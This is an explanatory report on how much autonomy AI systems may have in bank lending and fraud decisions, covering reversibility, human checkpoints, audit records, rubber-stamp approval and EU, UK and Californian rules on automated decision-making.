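Mills assessed how well the UK's financial rules would work at each level. One of them, the Senior Managers Regime, makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. He judges that it works well at Levels 1 to 3, and that at Level 4 accountability remains clear but oversight becomes more difficult. At Level 5, he expects accountability to remain clear but be harder to exercise, and firms to have trouble producing evidence of meaningful human control. For example, everyone would know which executive answers for lending, but she might struggle to show what she did to prevent one wrongful refusal among thousands.

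He also sees "deeper risks around consent, accountability, auditability and redress" at the observer end, because people there set limits in advance and look at the results afterwards. The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, also becomes harder to meet, because a system that makes many small decisions over time may harm customers before they notice.

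Mills lists what a customer needs to contest a result. She must be able to recognise that something has gone wrong, and the firm must have records of what happened and understand the decision logic well enough to explain it. There must also be a clear route for complaints, even when companies outside the usual relationship between customer and firm played a part. Mills doesn't list a reviewer who can change the result, so a firm could meet all these conditions with a complaints desk that has no power to correct a wrong decision. This is probably an oversight, since he calls for access to redress on the same pages.

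The point about other companies matters more as customers start to use their own agents. If the applicant's budgeting agent had filled in the form from an old list of debts, the bank's log would accurately show that the bank received a ratio of 30%, but not where the mistake arose. She might not know whether to complain to the bank or to the agent's supplier.

These ratings are a reviewer's judgement, based on 140 written submissions and many meetings, not on a count of failed complaints. Few firms yet run consequential decisions at Level 5 with the kind of agent he has in mind. He doesn't propose banning Level 5, though he doubts that full autonomy would fit the present framework or be acceptable to the British public. He recommends that the Financial Conduct Authority monitor how far firms move along the scale, clarify how existing rules apply and adapt some of them as systems pass Level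 4.

He is more specific about the human role. He thinks a firm should be clear about what the person in the loop is expected to do, what information she receives, when she can intervene and how the firm records her challenges, rather than simply report that she is there.

### Actions that are hard to undo

The level of autonomy does not measure what a system can do to a customer. Mills expects financial firms to automate routine tasks that they can easily reverse, and to put stronger controls on actions that matter more to customers. To do this, a bank needs to know how far, how fast and at what cost it can undo each action.

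Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, provide a scale for this purpose. They keep the five levels of autonomy and add five levels of *agency*, by which they mean what a system can perceive and affect:

- At agency level 1, it works only with material that someone gives it, for example to summarise a payslip.
- At level 2, it can also use safe local tools, such as a program that finds missing fields in a form.
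- At level 3, it can read outside sources, such as a credit register, but cannot change them.
- At level 4, it can make changes that people can cheaply undo, such as creating a draft or a pending record.
- At level 5, it can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments, final submissions and updates to an official record.

Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. An officer's approval may prevent a mistaken payment, but an approved payment is as difficult to recall as one that nobody looked at.

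Safin and Balta argue that a firm must consider the two scales together. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the firm should restrict what the system can do. A firm that keeps people closely involved can allow more powerful actions. One of their examples is an agent that scans new legislation without supervision and posts summaries to an internal page. The agent is highly autonomous but only reads its sources. A bank could similarly let a system watch for customers who are sliding into debt and list them for its staff. Safin and Balta draw curves to show which combinations are equally workable, but describe these as qualitative aids that still need empirical testing.

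Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Based on the action alone, they consider an autonomous read-only agent less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent considerably riskier.

Both papers leave open whose burdens count. Safin and Balta judge reversibility by how the tool works and how burdensome it is in practice to roll an action back. A bank can unfreeze an account with one click, so by that standard a freeze looks easy to undo, even if a customer's rent payment bounced in the meantime. The gate has to account for the burden on the customer too, since she needs the challenge to succeed in time.

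Safin and Balta disagree with Hsu and colleagues about whether sending a message is reversible, but both views are reasonable for their own cases. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose system sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. They class the emails as reversible because a colleague who receives the wrong document will notice and pass it on. Hsu and colleagues class external communication, including notices to customers, as hard to reverse. A customer who reads a refusal may give up or take a more expensive loan the same afternoon, and a second letter won't undo that.

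### Checkpoints, escalation and write staging

Safin and Balta describe several ways to change a system's position on the two scales, three of which affect how much autonomy a bank could justify in lending.

A *checkpoint* is a fixed pause at which a person must review the work, however confident the system is. It lowers the level of autonomy at one step, which can justify a higher level at the others. The bank could let its system collect documents, work out ratios and approve loans at Level 5, and stop for an officer only when it is about to refuse one. Without the checkpoint, the bank might have to keep the whole process at Level 4 because one step can do serious harm.

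The person at the checkpoint can be the customer. In another of Safin and Balta's examples, a tool matches project ideas to public funding programmes. Before it searches, it shows the applicant a profile with the amount, place and type of project, which she can correct. A bank could likewise show customers a list of their loans before scoring them. The woman in the earlier example would probably notice the repaid loan within a minute, without taking up an officer's time. The bank would need to verify her correction, since some applicants would delete debts they still owe. The method works only for facts that customers can recognise, not for predictions about them.

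*Escalation* is a pause that the system itself triggers, for instance when its confidence is low or its inputs conflict. It allows Level 5 for ordinary cases and sends doubtful ones to a person. The public body that sorts documents first used a checkpoint where an expert confirmed every email. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers removed the checkpoint and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta give no error rates for either arrangement, and a misdirected receipt does much less damage than a wrongful refusal.

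Escalation would probably also miss the error in the loan case. The file is complete and shows a ratio of 30%, so nothing in it would prompt the system to escalate. The bank could instead escalate every refusal within 20 points of the pass mark. An officer would then review her score of 484, but he would find the mistake only if he checked the debts at their source. It would be better to compare the bank's file with a credit register and escalate to an officer whenever one shows a loan as open and the other as closed.

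*Write staging* saves the system's action as a draft before it enters the official record, so that someone can discard a wrong draft without changing the record. This turns an action at agency level 5 into one at level 4 until the bank commits it. A bank could send the applicant a provisional refusal with its reasons and give her seven days to respond before making it final. She would send in her closing statement, and the bank would correct the ratio and score her again. This may be the most promising route to Level 5 for refusals, because the customer can object before the decision takes effect.

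With staging, though, most applicants would wait another week for a final answer despite having nothing to correct. The draft also protects the bank's records better than it protects the customer, who has no money during those seven days either way. Staging suits decisions where a short delay does little harm, but it doesn't help someone who needs to get into her account tonight.

### What an agent that refuses loans must leave behind

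Older scoring systems only produce a number. An AI agent can also write the letter, close the application and update the customer's file, and several agents may share the work. Han describes a lender with three agents. A retrieval agent collects and summarises the applicant's data, a risk agent turns the summary into an assessment, and a third agent decides.

Suppose the retrieval agent finds four loans, one with a note that the customer says she has repaid it, and writes "four loans outstanding". The risk agent calculates a ratio of 30%. The deciding agent refuses and reports that her debts are too high. Its explanation fits what it received, but the retrieval agent had already left out the note, the one detail that would have exposed the mistake.

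Han expresses this loss as a mathematical limit. For three agents,

I(C;Y) ≤ η₂ × η₃ × I(C;S₁).

Here C is the original case, S₁ is the first agent's summary and Y is the decision. I(C;Y) measures how much the decision reveals about the case, and I(C;S₁) measures how much the summary does. Each η is at most 1 and limits the share of that information a later agent can pass on. If both are 0.8, the decision can carry at most 64% of the summary's information about the case. This limit applies when each agent sees only the previous agent's output. A bank can avoid it by giving the deciding agent the original file, and it can save every agent's inputs and outputs to help explain the decision later.

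The records a bank must keep depend on the agent's authority. An agent that only summarises an applicant's file leaves the lending decision to a person, who can answer for it. If the bank authorises the same agent to refuse the loan, Han argues, the records must support a later explanation, audit and review of that refusal. The burden of proof is heavier in the second case, even if the model is identical.

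Han offers three ways to close a gap between authority and evidence. The bank can require human approval, for example for large loans, which reduces the authority it delegates. It can keep an accurate record of the data, tool results and handoffs that produced the decision. Or it can preserve the exact model, data and settings so that somebody can rerun the case.

The trace has to be faithful as well as complete. Han multiplies the two measures, so records covering 90% of the relevant steps are worth nothing as an explanation if they don't reflect what drove the result. In Safin and Balta's document-sorting system, one agent writes a justification for every classification, using a summary of the document and the output of separate classifiers. Because that agent did not do the classifying, a fluent justification could differ from what drove the classifiers' output. A lender that copied this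 design would have to test whether its letters give the real reasons.

Rerunning the case may be impossible if the model belongs to an outside supplier. In one of Han's experiments, which used credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine model update changed an applicant's score by only 0.0092, but that was enough to move it across the lender's threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal.

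A bank that saved the inputs and reasons when it refused the customer can still tell her why, and Han notes that it can do this without the supplier's help. But to find out whether a ratio of 22% would have given her the 16 points she lacked, the bank needs the model it used then. It could score her with the current model instead, which might get her the loan but wouldn't settle whether the refusal was wrong.

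A single update to a shared system could affect many lenders at once. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two systems handled 78% to 90% of the automated credit decisions each year. The figures show that lenders depend on the same systems, but not that any lender has lost the ability to reconstruct its decisions.

Being able to repeat a decision also doesn't prove that it was a good one, since a program that refused everyone would give the same answer on every run. Han reports that in tests with real credit applications, a system could be perfectly reproducible even when it no longer distinguished between cases.

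### Evidence that a person really approved

If human approval reduces the evidence a bank has to keep, it matters whether the approval is genuine. In a working draft, Hsu and colleagues propose a standard record of what a financial agent may do and how well a firm has tested it. They define five tiers of agents, T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. Their example is a loan-origination agent that gathers credit and income data and fills in the application, but pauses for approval before each change to the bank's systems.

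A firm cannot claim that a deployment is T2 just because its software has an approval step. The approval logs have to show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit a proposal and sometimes reject one. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals reflexively, the deployment counts as T3, regardless of its settings. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and requests help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting harmless but incorrect proposals and counting how many of them reviewers catch.

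If the bank's officers approve 300 proposed refusals in a month, spend about eight seconds on each and change none, the bank has no working check before the letters go out, even if it calls the system Level 4. It should either repair the approval step or meet the gate as if the system ran alone. Planted errors help to interpret such a log, because officers would also reject few proposals from a very accurate model. If the bank added 20 files with an obviously repaid loan to the queue and the officers caught only three, the model's accuracy would not explain their quick approvals.

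Under this rule, Han's suggestion that a bank can require less evidence by adding human approval holds only if the reviewer could have decided otherwise and sometimes does. A reviewer who approves refusals without examining them adds no reason for the decision to the record.

Hsu and colleagues restrict the record to whether an agent stays within its limits, so it does not cover fairness or explainability. A lender could therefore have an impressive record for its agent and still send the applicant an uninformative letter. Hsu and colleagues also have not shown that customers fare better at firms that follow their scheme, which is still open for comment.

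### Four choices for one lender

The following example applies the gate to a bank. The bank and all the time limits and figures are invented. The bank keeps good logs, but its appeals desk takes about three weeks to answer, and the bank has no way to treat a refusal as provisional.

**Answering a balance query: Level 5.** Telling a customer her balance is not a decision about her, and the system only has to read a record. If it tells her she has €1,240 when she has €240, she may overspend, so the bank should keep a record of the answers and correct mistakes. It must also verify the customer's identity. But having an employee approve each answer would cause delay and add very little protection.

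**Approving a loan (Level 5, up to €10,000).** The scale that Hsu and colleagues use classes moving money as irreversible, so an approval that pays out at once is harder to undo than a refusal. But the bank bears most of that risk and can limit it. Safin and Balta recommend building such limits into the tool, so that it rejects a forbidden action even if the model attempts it. The payment tool would then block any payout above €10,000.

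A customer whose loan is approved is unlikely to dispute the decision. She could still be harmed by a loan she can't afford, so the bank makes the affordability check impossible to skip and lets her return the money within 14 days. If the approved interest rate is much higher than the one she applied for, the bank treats the approval as a partial refusal, because she may well want to contest the rate.

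Refusing a loan is a Level 4 decision. An officer must look at the debts and their sources before the refusal letter goes out, because appeals take three weeks and a customer who got an automatic refusal would often win too late for it to matter.

If the bank handles 1,000 applications a month and refuses 300, its officers need 75 hours to check the refusals at 15 minutes each. Checking the 700 approvals the same way would take another 175 hours and help customers much less. The bank therefore has good reason to give the AI more autonomy over approvals than over refusals.

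The bank could later move refusals to Level 5 as well. Applicants would have to see their debts before the system scored them, and get a provisional refusal with reasons and a week to respond. The appeals desk would have to answer within that week. The bank would then meet the conditions for Level 5, though people who think only a person should judge another person would still object.

**An account freeze for suspected fraud can start at Level 5 but should continue at Level 4.** For example, someone logs in at 23:40 from an unfamiliar phone and tries to send €6,000, nearly the whole balance, to an account opened that day. If the system waits for an officer, the money may be gone. Hsu and colleagues class a hold as partially reversible and a completed payment as irreversible, so wrongly blocking the transfer is a safer mistake than wrongly allowing it. They give the similar example of an agent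 that declines card payments within milliseconds under fixed rules, without prior approval.

The case for acting first weakens the longer the freeze lasts. An honest customer loses little if it lasts until one in the morning, but by the third day her rent payment may have bounced. The bank therefore tells her immediately which payment caused the freeze and what proof would lift it, but withholds the exact detection pattern to avoid helping fraudsters. An employee with the power to lift the freeze must review it within two hours. The freeze ends after 24 hours unless that employee has renewed it and recorded why.

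This arrangement needs somebody on duty at night. If the bank won't pay for that, it should let the system hold only the €6,000 transfer until morning, without blocking the customer's card or her rent payment.

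## The case for forbidding significant decisions by machine alone

The bank in the last example could move its loan refusals to Level 5 once it had better safeguards for applicants. Supporters of a stricter position think better safeguards are not enough. They think a machine should make significant decisions alone only in exceptional cases, and that a firm must show its case is exceptional before it starts. European data protection law broadly follows this approach.

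They object mainly to relying on rights that customers exercise afterwards. To use such a right, the woman who was refused €8,000 has to realise that a program decided her case, find out that she may object, work out that an old loan is the problem, and prove it. The bank already has her file, the scorecard and staff who understand both. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from a network of European digital rights groups, warns that looser rules would leave individuals to show, after the fact, why an automated decision should not apply to them. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, argues that if lawmakers drop a firm's duty to document something, the people the firm harmed may find the violation harder to prove, and a court may have to reconstruct facts that the firm once had to record.

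EDRi also defends the European rule as a limit on automation "as a mode of governance", meant to stop automated decisions from becoming the normal way to hand out jobs, credit and welfare. A customer who appeals against a refusal cannot raise that issue, because even if she wins, the bank will go on deciding everyone else's case in the same way.

An earlier human check protects applicants better than an appeal only if it catches more errors. Suppose 15 of the bank's 300 refusals in a month are wrong. If a third of those applicants object and win, appeals correct five refusals. An officer who must approve every refusal reviews all 15 wrong ones, including those of people who would never have complained, but she must spot more than five to do better than the appeals desk.

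### The rule and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated if no person plays a meaningful part in it. The refused applicant is covered if no officer considered her case.

The article has three exceptions. A firm may automate the decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her rights, or if she has explicitly consented.

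Where a firm relies on contract or consent, paragraph 3 requires safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions authorised by law. If a national law let banks freeze accounts automatically on suspicion of fraud, a customer would have to look in that law for a way to reach a person. Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records, in all these decisions.

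Article 22 therefore limits significant decisions to Level 4 by default. The system may propose a refusal, and an officer may approve it if she genuinely makes the decision. The bank can go to Level 5 only under one of the exceptions. This is stricter than the gate described earlier, because without an exception an automatic refusal is unlawful even if the bank keeps excellent logs and handles appeals quickly.

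### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids these decisions outright or only lets people object to them. The article is worded as a "right" and appears among other rights, such as access to one's data, that people use by making a request. If it works the same way, a bank could refuse thousands of applicants automatically and involve an officer only when somebody invoked the right, so Level 5 would be allowed for everyone else. If the article is a prohibition, every automatic refusal outside the exceptions breaks the law, whether or not anyone complains.

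The consent exception is a good argument for the prohibition. If a customer's silence were enough to permit an automated decision, no bank would need her explicit consent. The purpose of the rule also supports a prohibition, since a customer who doesn't know that a machine decided her case cannot invoke a right against the decision. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that the EU's Court of Justice endorsed a "prohibition in principle" in *SCHUFA*.

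The word "right" is compatible with that result. A householder's right not to have her home searched without a warrant doesn't depend on her objecting at the door. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note by the presidency of the Council of the EU, likewise describes Article 22 as both a prohibition with limited exemptions and "rights-based".

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves Article 22 in place and adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that price life or health insurance, but not systems that detect financial fraud. These duties would cover the €8,000 refusal, but not the price of car insurance or an account freeze for suspected fraud.

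Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a Level 5 system could comply, but probably not if its observer had only an off-switch.

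Article 26 applies to the firm that uses the system, in this case the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs, and tell customers that a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The applicant would learn from that notice that a system was involved, which she needs to know before she can object. The bank must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, but this duty is less useful to her, because a debt ratio is relevant to a loan even when the figure is wrong. She would do better to rely on the GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate.

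Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a significant decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a firm bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if an employee made the decision. At Levels 3 and 4, an officer who seriously considers the score of 484 and then refuses the loan may take the case outside Article 22, but the applicant could still ask for an explanation under Article 86.

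The right under Article 86 applies only if the applicant considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already give her the same right. The Court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment on explanations under the GDPR affects whether it does. Article 86 also does not entitle her to a reviewer, so after a genuine human decision at Level 4, she might get the reasons for her refusal but have nobody who must reconsider it.

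These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed many of them. According to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI used as a safety component in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 26 should therefore bind lenders from December 2027.

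The date when Article 86 starts to apply is less clear. The article is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the chapter on high-risk systems, and most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. But a bank could argue that a right concerning high-risk systems has no effect until the rules defining those systems apply, so a refused applicant should probably not count on that right before December 2027.

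### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus to simplify the EU's digital rules. The AI Act's new dates come from one part of the package. Another part would change Article 22 of the GDPR in two ways. The article would say that a significant decision "may be" based solely on automated processing where one of the three conditions is met. It would also allow a firm to treat automation as necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made another way.

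EDRi objected that the first change turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Both versions forbid the same decisions, namely those that meet none of the conditions. But the change could still matter in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly.

The second change would do more because it affects which decisions meet the conditions. EDRi argues that automation is necessary only if the contract cannot achieve its purpose without it, and that being cheaper or easier to scale is not enough. It says the Commission's wording makes the test circular. A lender could advertise an answer within 60 seconds, build its service around that promise, and then claim that only a machine can keep it.

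EDRi also complained that such a change needed a full legislative process and did not belong in a simplification package. The news site netzpolitik.org notes on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission made the proposal without first doing a comprehensive impact assessment.

The EU's data protection authorities gave a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. According to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*, they warned that a narrower definition of personal data could noticeably reduce people's protection. EDRi explains that if data fall outside the GDPR, its restrictions on automated decisions no longer apply. The loan applicant has less to fear from a narrower definition because her bank knows who she is.

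The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, began to revise the proposal in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22, and in *The Digital Omnibus* it described the attempt to weaken the article as "no longer present".

That was true of the article's structure, but part of the second change came back. According to the presidency's April note, several delegations had asked for a text that kept the prohibition. The note puts the Commission's point about contracts in Recital 38, which would not be binding. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft of 21 May, keeps that arrangement.

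| Version | Form of the rule | Is automation "necessary" for a contract if a human could decide? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR in force | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions | The article doesn't say |
| Commission, November 2025 | A permission, if one of three conditions is met | It can be, under the article itself |
| Council draft, May 2026 | A right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions | It can be, but only Recital 38 says so |

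The May draft also tells firms to use the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* solutions. A bank would have to compare one scoring model with another, but it would not have to compare a model with a loan officer, which is the comparison EDRi cares about most.

Barczentewicz, who favours the Commission's reforms, was disappointed for the opposite reason. He calls the point about contracts the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22 and regrets that it remains only in a recital. He also objects that the draft makes the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, responsible for specifying criteria for decisions based on profiling. But the GDPR already gives the Board that task, and the draft mostly updates the reference to match the rearranged article.

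The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the GDPR changes without mentioning Article 22, and the May wording may not be final. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position. According to Lider, members had tabled 1,840 amendments by the summer, and the lead negotiators hoped for committee votes before February 2027. In mid-November 2026, netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned, and the existing Article 22 applies for now.

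### Do the exceptions consume the rule?

One objection to the strict position is that Article 22 forbids almost nothing a bank wants to do. Every loan application is a step towards a contract, so the contract exception seems to cover lending. If that exception doesn't apply, the bank can add a consent box to its form, and most people who need the money will tick it.

EDRi answers the point about contracts with its strict test of necessity. The bank in the earlier example needs 75 hours a month to check 300 refusals. A lender with a hundred times as many would need 7,500 hours, or about 50 full-time officers. Avoiding that expense is an understandable reason to automate, but it doesn't show that the lender couldn't offer loans without automation. EDRi acknowledges that large firms can plausibly argue that automation is necessary.

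Consent is also hard to rely on, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an applicant has little freedom if she must either accept an automated decision or go without the loan. A bank that wants to rely on consent should therefore have a loan officer decide the applications of people who decline.

The weakness of the strict test is that a human could theoretically make almost any decision, as Barczentewicz's account of the Commission's change suggests. If that possibility always ruled out necessity, the contract exception would almost never apply. A better test would be whether a person could make the decision in the time the contract really requires. No employee can approve a card payment while the customer stands at the till, but a loan officer can read an application by the next day. Customers who want a loan within 60 seconds could consent to an automated decision.

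On this reading, the exceptions leave most of the rule intact. If Recital 38 becomes law and courts follow it, the objection becomes much stronger. Lenders could then refuse ordinary applications at Level 5 as long as they provided the safeguards, which is close to the approach the UK has already chosen.

### Does the rule delay harmless decisions?

Article 22 covers decisions with legal effects even when the customer welcomes them. An approved loan creates a contract, so outside the exceptions an officer would have to check approvals too. In the earlier example, checking 700 approvals takes 175 hours a month. A customer whose fridge breaks on a Friday evening might have to wait until Monday for an answer the system could have given her in a minute.

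Supporters can reply that the rule does not cover trivial decisions, so a bank may still answer balance queries and send payment reminders automatically. Lawmakers can authorise automatic fraud checks, where a delay could cost the customer her money. For loans, the bank could ask applicants to consent only to automatic approval, and send every proposed refusal to an officer. Applicants would be freer to withhold consent, because they would risk a wait of a day or two but not the loan.

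Some delay would remain. If 15 of the 300 refusals are wrong, the other 285 applicants wait for an officer to confirm a correct refusal. A day's wait seems reasonable if it means catching some of the 15 errors before they do harm, but three weeks would be too long, especially for people who need to look for a loan elsewhere.

The reply is weakest for approvals, because a customer who gets the loan she asked for has little to contest. A rule limited to adverse decisions, including loans at a worse rate than the customer applied for, would serve the supporters' purpose with less delay. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's May draft makes that distinction.

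## The case for allowing automation with safeguards

Supporters of a more permissive rule would let the bank's system send all 300 refusals immediately, so the 285 correctly refused applicants would not have to wait for an officer. They accept that a refused customer may need a human, but only once she disputes the result, and the officer would spend her time on those cases. On this view, a bank may refuse loans at Level 5, with no employee looking at a case beforehand, if customers have a working way to challenge the decision.

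The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the term automated decision-making (ADM) only for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Its draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), lists benefits including faster decisions, less variation between employees, and criteria that a firm can audit and improve. It adds that automation helps small firms grow, which can bring customers better offers, but warns that errors such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people. If a credit register is slow to remove repaid loans, a consistent system will misjudge everyone affected in the same way, though the bank can correct all those decisions at once when it finds the fault.

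An officer who reviews only the refusals that applicants contest can spend more time on each. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank refuses 300 applicants and 30 object. Checking every refusal for 15 minutes would take the officer 75 hours. In the same time, she could spend two and a half hours on each objection. She would also start with information the file lacks, such as an applicant's statement that one of the loans is closed. The argument only works if few people object and those few include most of the people the bank has wronged.

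British financial firms have so far made little use of fully autonomous AI. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 75% of financial firms used AI. Of their AI applications, 55% involved automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The assessment also cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. That figure does not show whether a right to reach a person afterwards would resolve those concerns.

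### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Article 22A defines significant decisions and solely automated decisions much as EU law does. A decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a similarly significant effect, and says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can also have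 such an effect.

If a bank's software refuses applicants whose credit score is below a pass mark of 500, the refusal would very probably count as the system's own decision, even if the bank argues that its staff made the decision when they set the pass mark. The ICO does exclude simple rules that staff set and software applies, such as a shop's choice of which payment cards to accept. But calculating a credit score involves evaluating the applicant's personal information, and this happens before the pass mark is applied.

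Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for special category data, which include information about health, ethnicity and religion. A firm may not take a significant decision by machine alone if the decision is based even partly on such data, unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The rule could apply to a lender that searches bank statements for signs of risk if, for example, its model draws conclusions from regular payments to a clinic.

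The same article also bars automated decisions that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose the law has approved in advance so that firms need not weigh it against the interests of the people affected. Preventing crime is one such purpose, so a bank that automatically freezes accounts over suspected fraud needs a different legal basis.

A firm may automate all other significant decisions if it has the four safeguards in Article 22C. It must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. The firm doesn't have to show that automation is necessary for the contract, a test that EDRi defends and the EU's Digital Omnibus would loosen.

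The UK text gives the customer more than the EU's Article 22 in two ways. Its safeguards also cover decisions that a law authorises, and they include giving the customer information about the decision, which the EU mentions only in a recital.

However, the UK safeguards, like the EU's, cover only decisions that are *solely* automated. An applicant refused by an officer can still use her general rights to see her data and have errors corrected, but Article 22C gives her no right to have a person review the refusal. Supporters can argue that a person has already decided her case, but that does little to protect her if the officer trusted the 30% figure on file.

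Article 22D lets the government change much of this through regulations that Parliament must approve. Ministers can specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect. They can also add safeguards, set out how and when firms must provide them, and name measures that are not sufficient. They cannot use the power over safeguards to amend Article 22C.

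### What the regulator asks of each safeguard

Article 22C lists the safeguards in only four short lines, so their value to a customer depends on how the ICO and the courts interpret them. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (March 2026) interprets the first, the duty to provide information about a decision, generously. The information must concern the individual customer's outcome, so a firm can't just repeat the general description in its privacy notice. A loan applicant might need to know which data the system processed, what period they covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The firm should also tell her whether data from another organisation influenced the result. In the example, that would point the customer to the credit register as the likely source of the mistake.

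The firm must give a concise rationale for the individual decision and explain how to challenge it. The ICO says the firm should explain how to challenge the decision when it delivers it. The ICO also recommends a system that produces an audit trail of the key decision points. The draft distinguishes throughout between what a firm "must" do and what it "should" do, and the audit trail is only a "should". That seems too weak for a bank at Level 5, where the log is the only source of reasons.

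The ICO wants customers to be able to make representations, which means adding facts or arguments, quickly and easily. It says that good information at the start makes their representations more relevant. How a firm arranges this process may depend on the effect of the decision and on how far the customer can reverse or soften that effect in the time available.

Human intervention is a review after the decision. The ICO says the reviewer should have suitable training, the authority to change the result, and access to the original facts and anything the customer has sent. The customer must be able to start the review, so spot checks don't count. The firm should record how the reviewer reached a conclusion and track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may mean the system is faulty.

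The draft covers contesting in much less detail. A firm must give people a way to challenge or appeal a decision and tell them about it, but the process needn't be complicated. The ICO accepts that people will often make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the decision all at once, so an applicant could do all three in one letter.

The firm must act on a request without undue delay and within one month, though it can take two more months if the request is complex. A month is too long for an applicant who needs a car to get to work or a customer with a frozen account, so a bank could meet the legal deadline and still not give them the workable way to challenge a decision that the argument for safeguards requires.

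Firms still have no final code to work from. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft guidance on 29 May. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, but none seems to have appeared by mid-November. Separate regulations require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), those regulations were to come into force on 12 May and the code was expected before the end of 2026. But A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026), dated 18 November, describes the ICO as still gathering evidence for the code.

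Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports the ICO's view that a firm must apply the rules to an AI agent's whole workflow, because several small decisions can together have a significant effect. A lender that used separate agents to retrieve data, assess risk and make the decision could not avoid the safeguards by having an employee approve one step in the middle.

### California and Colorado

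California's privacy law takes a similar approach. The state's privacy agency completed regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in a significant decision, such as granting or denying a loan. They do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

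The business notifies the customer before it uses the technology on her, and she has a right to opt out. She can also ask how the technology processed her information to produce its output, and how the business used that output to make its decision. The opt-out is stronger than anything in the UK's Article 22C because she can use it before there is a decision to dispute.

But a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets the customer appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the technology and consider what she submits. This exception is close to a pure safeguards position, since a firm that provides a real appeal can automate without asking the customer first. Most large firms will probably choose it, because an appeals desk handles only the people who complain, while an opt-out requires a second process that can decide any case from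 the start.

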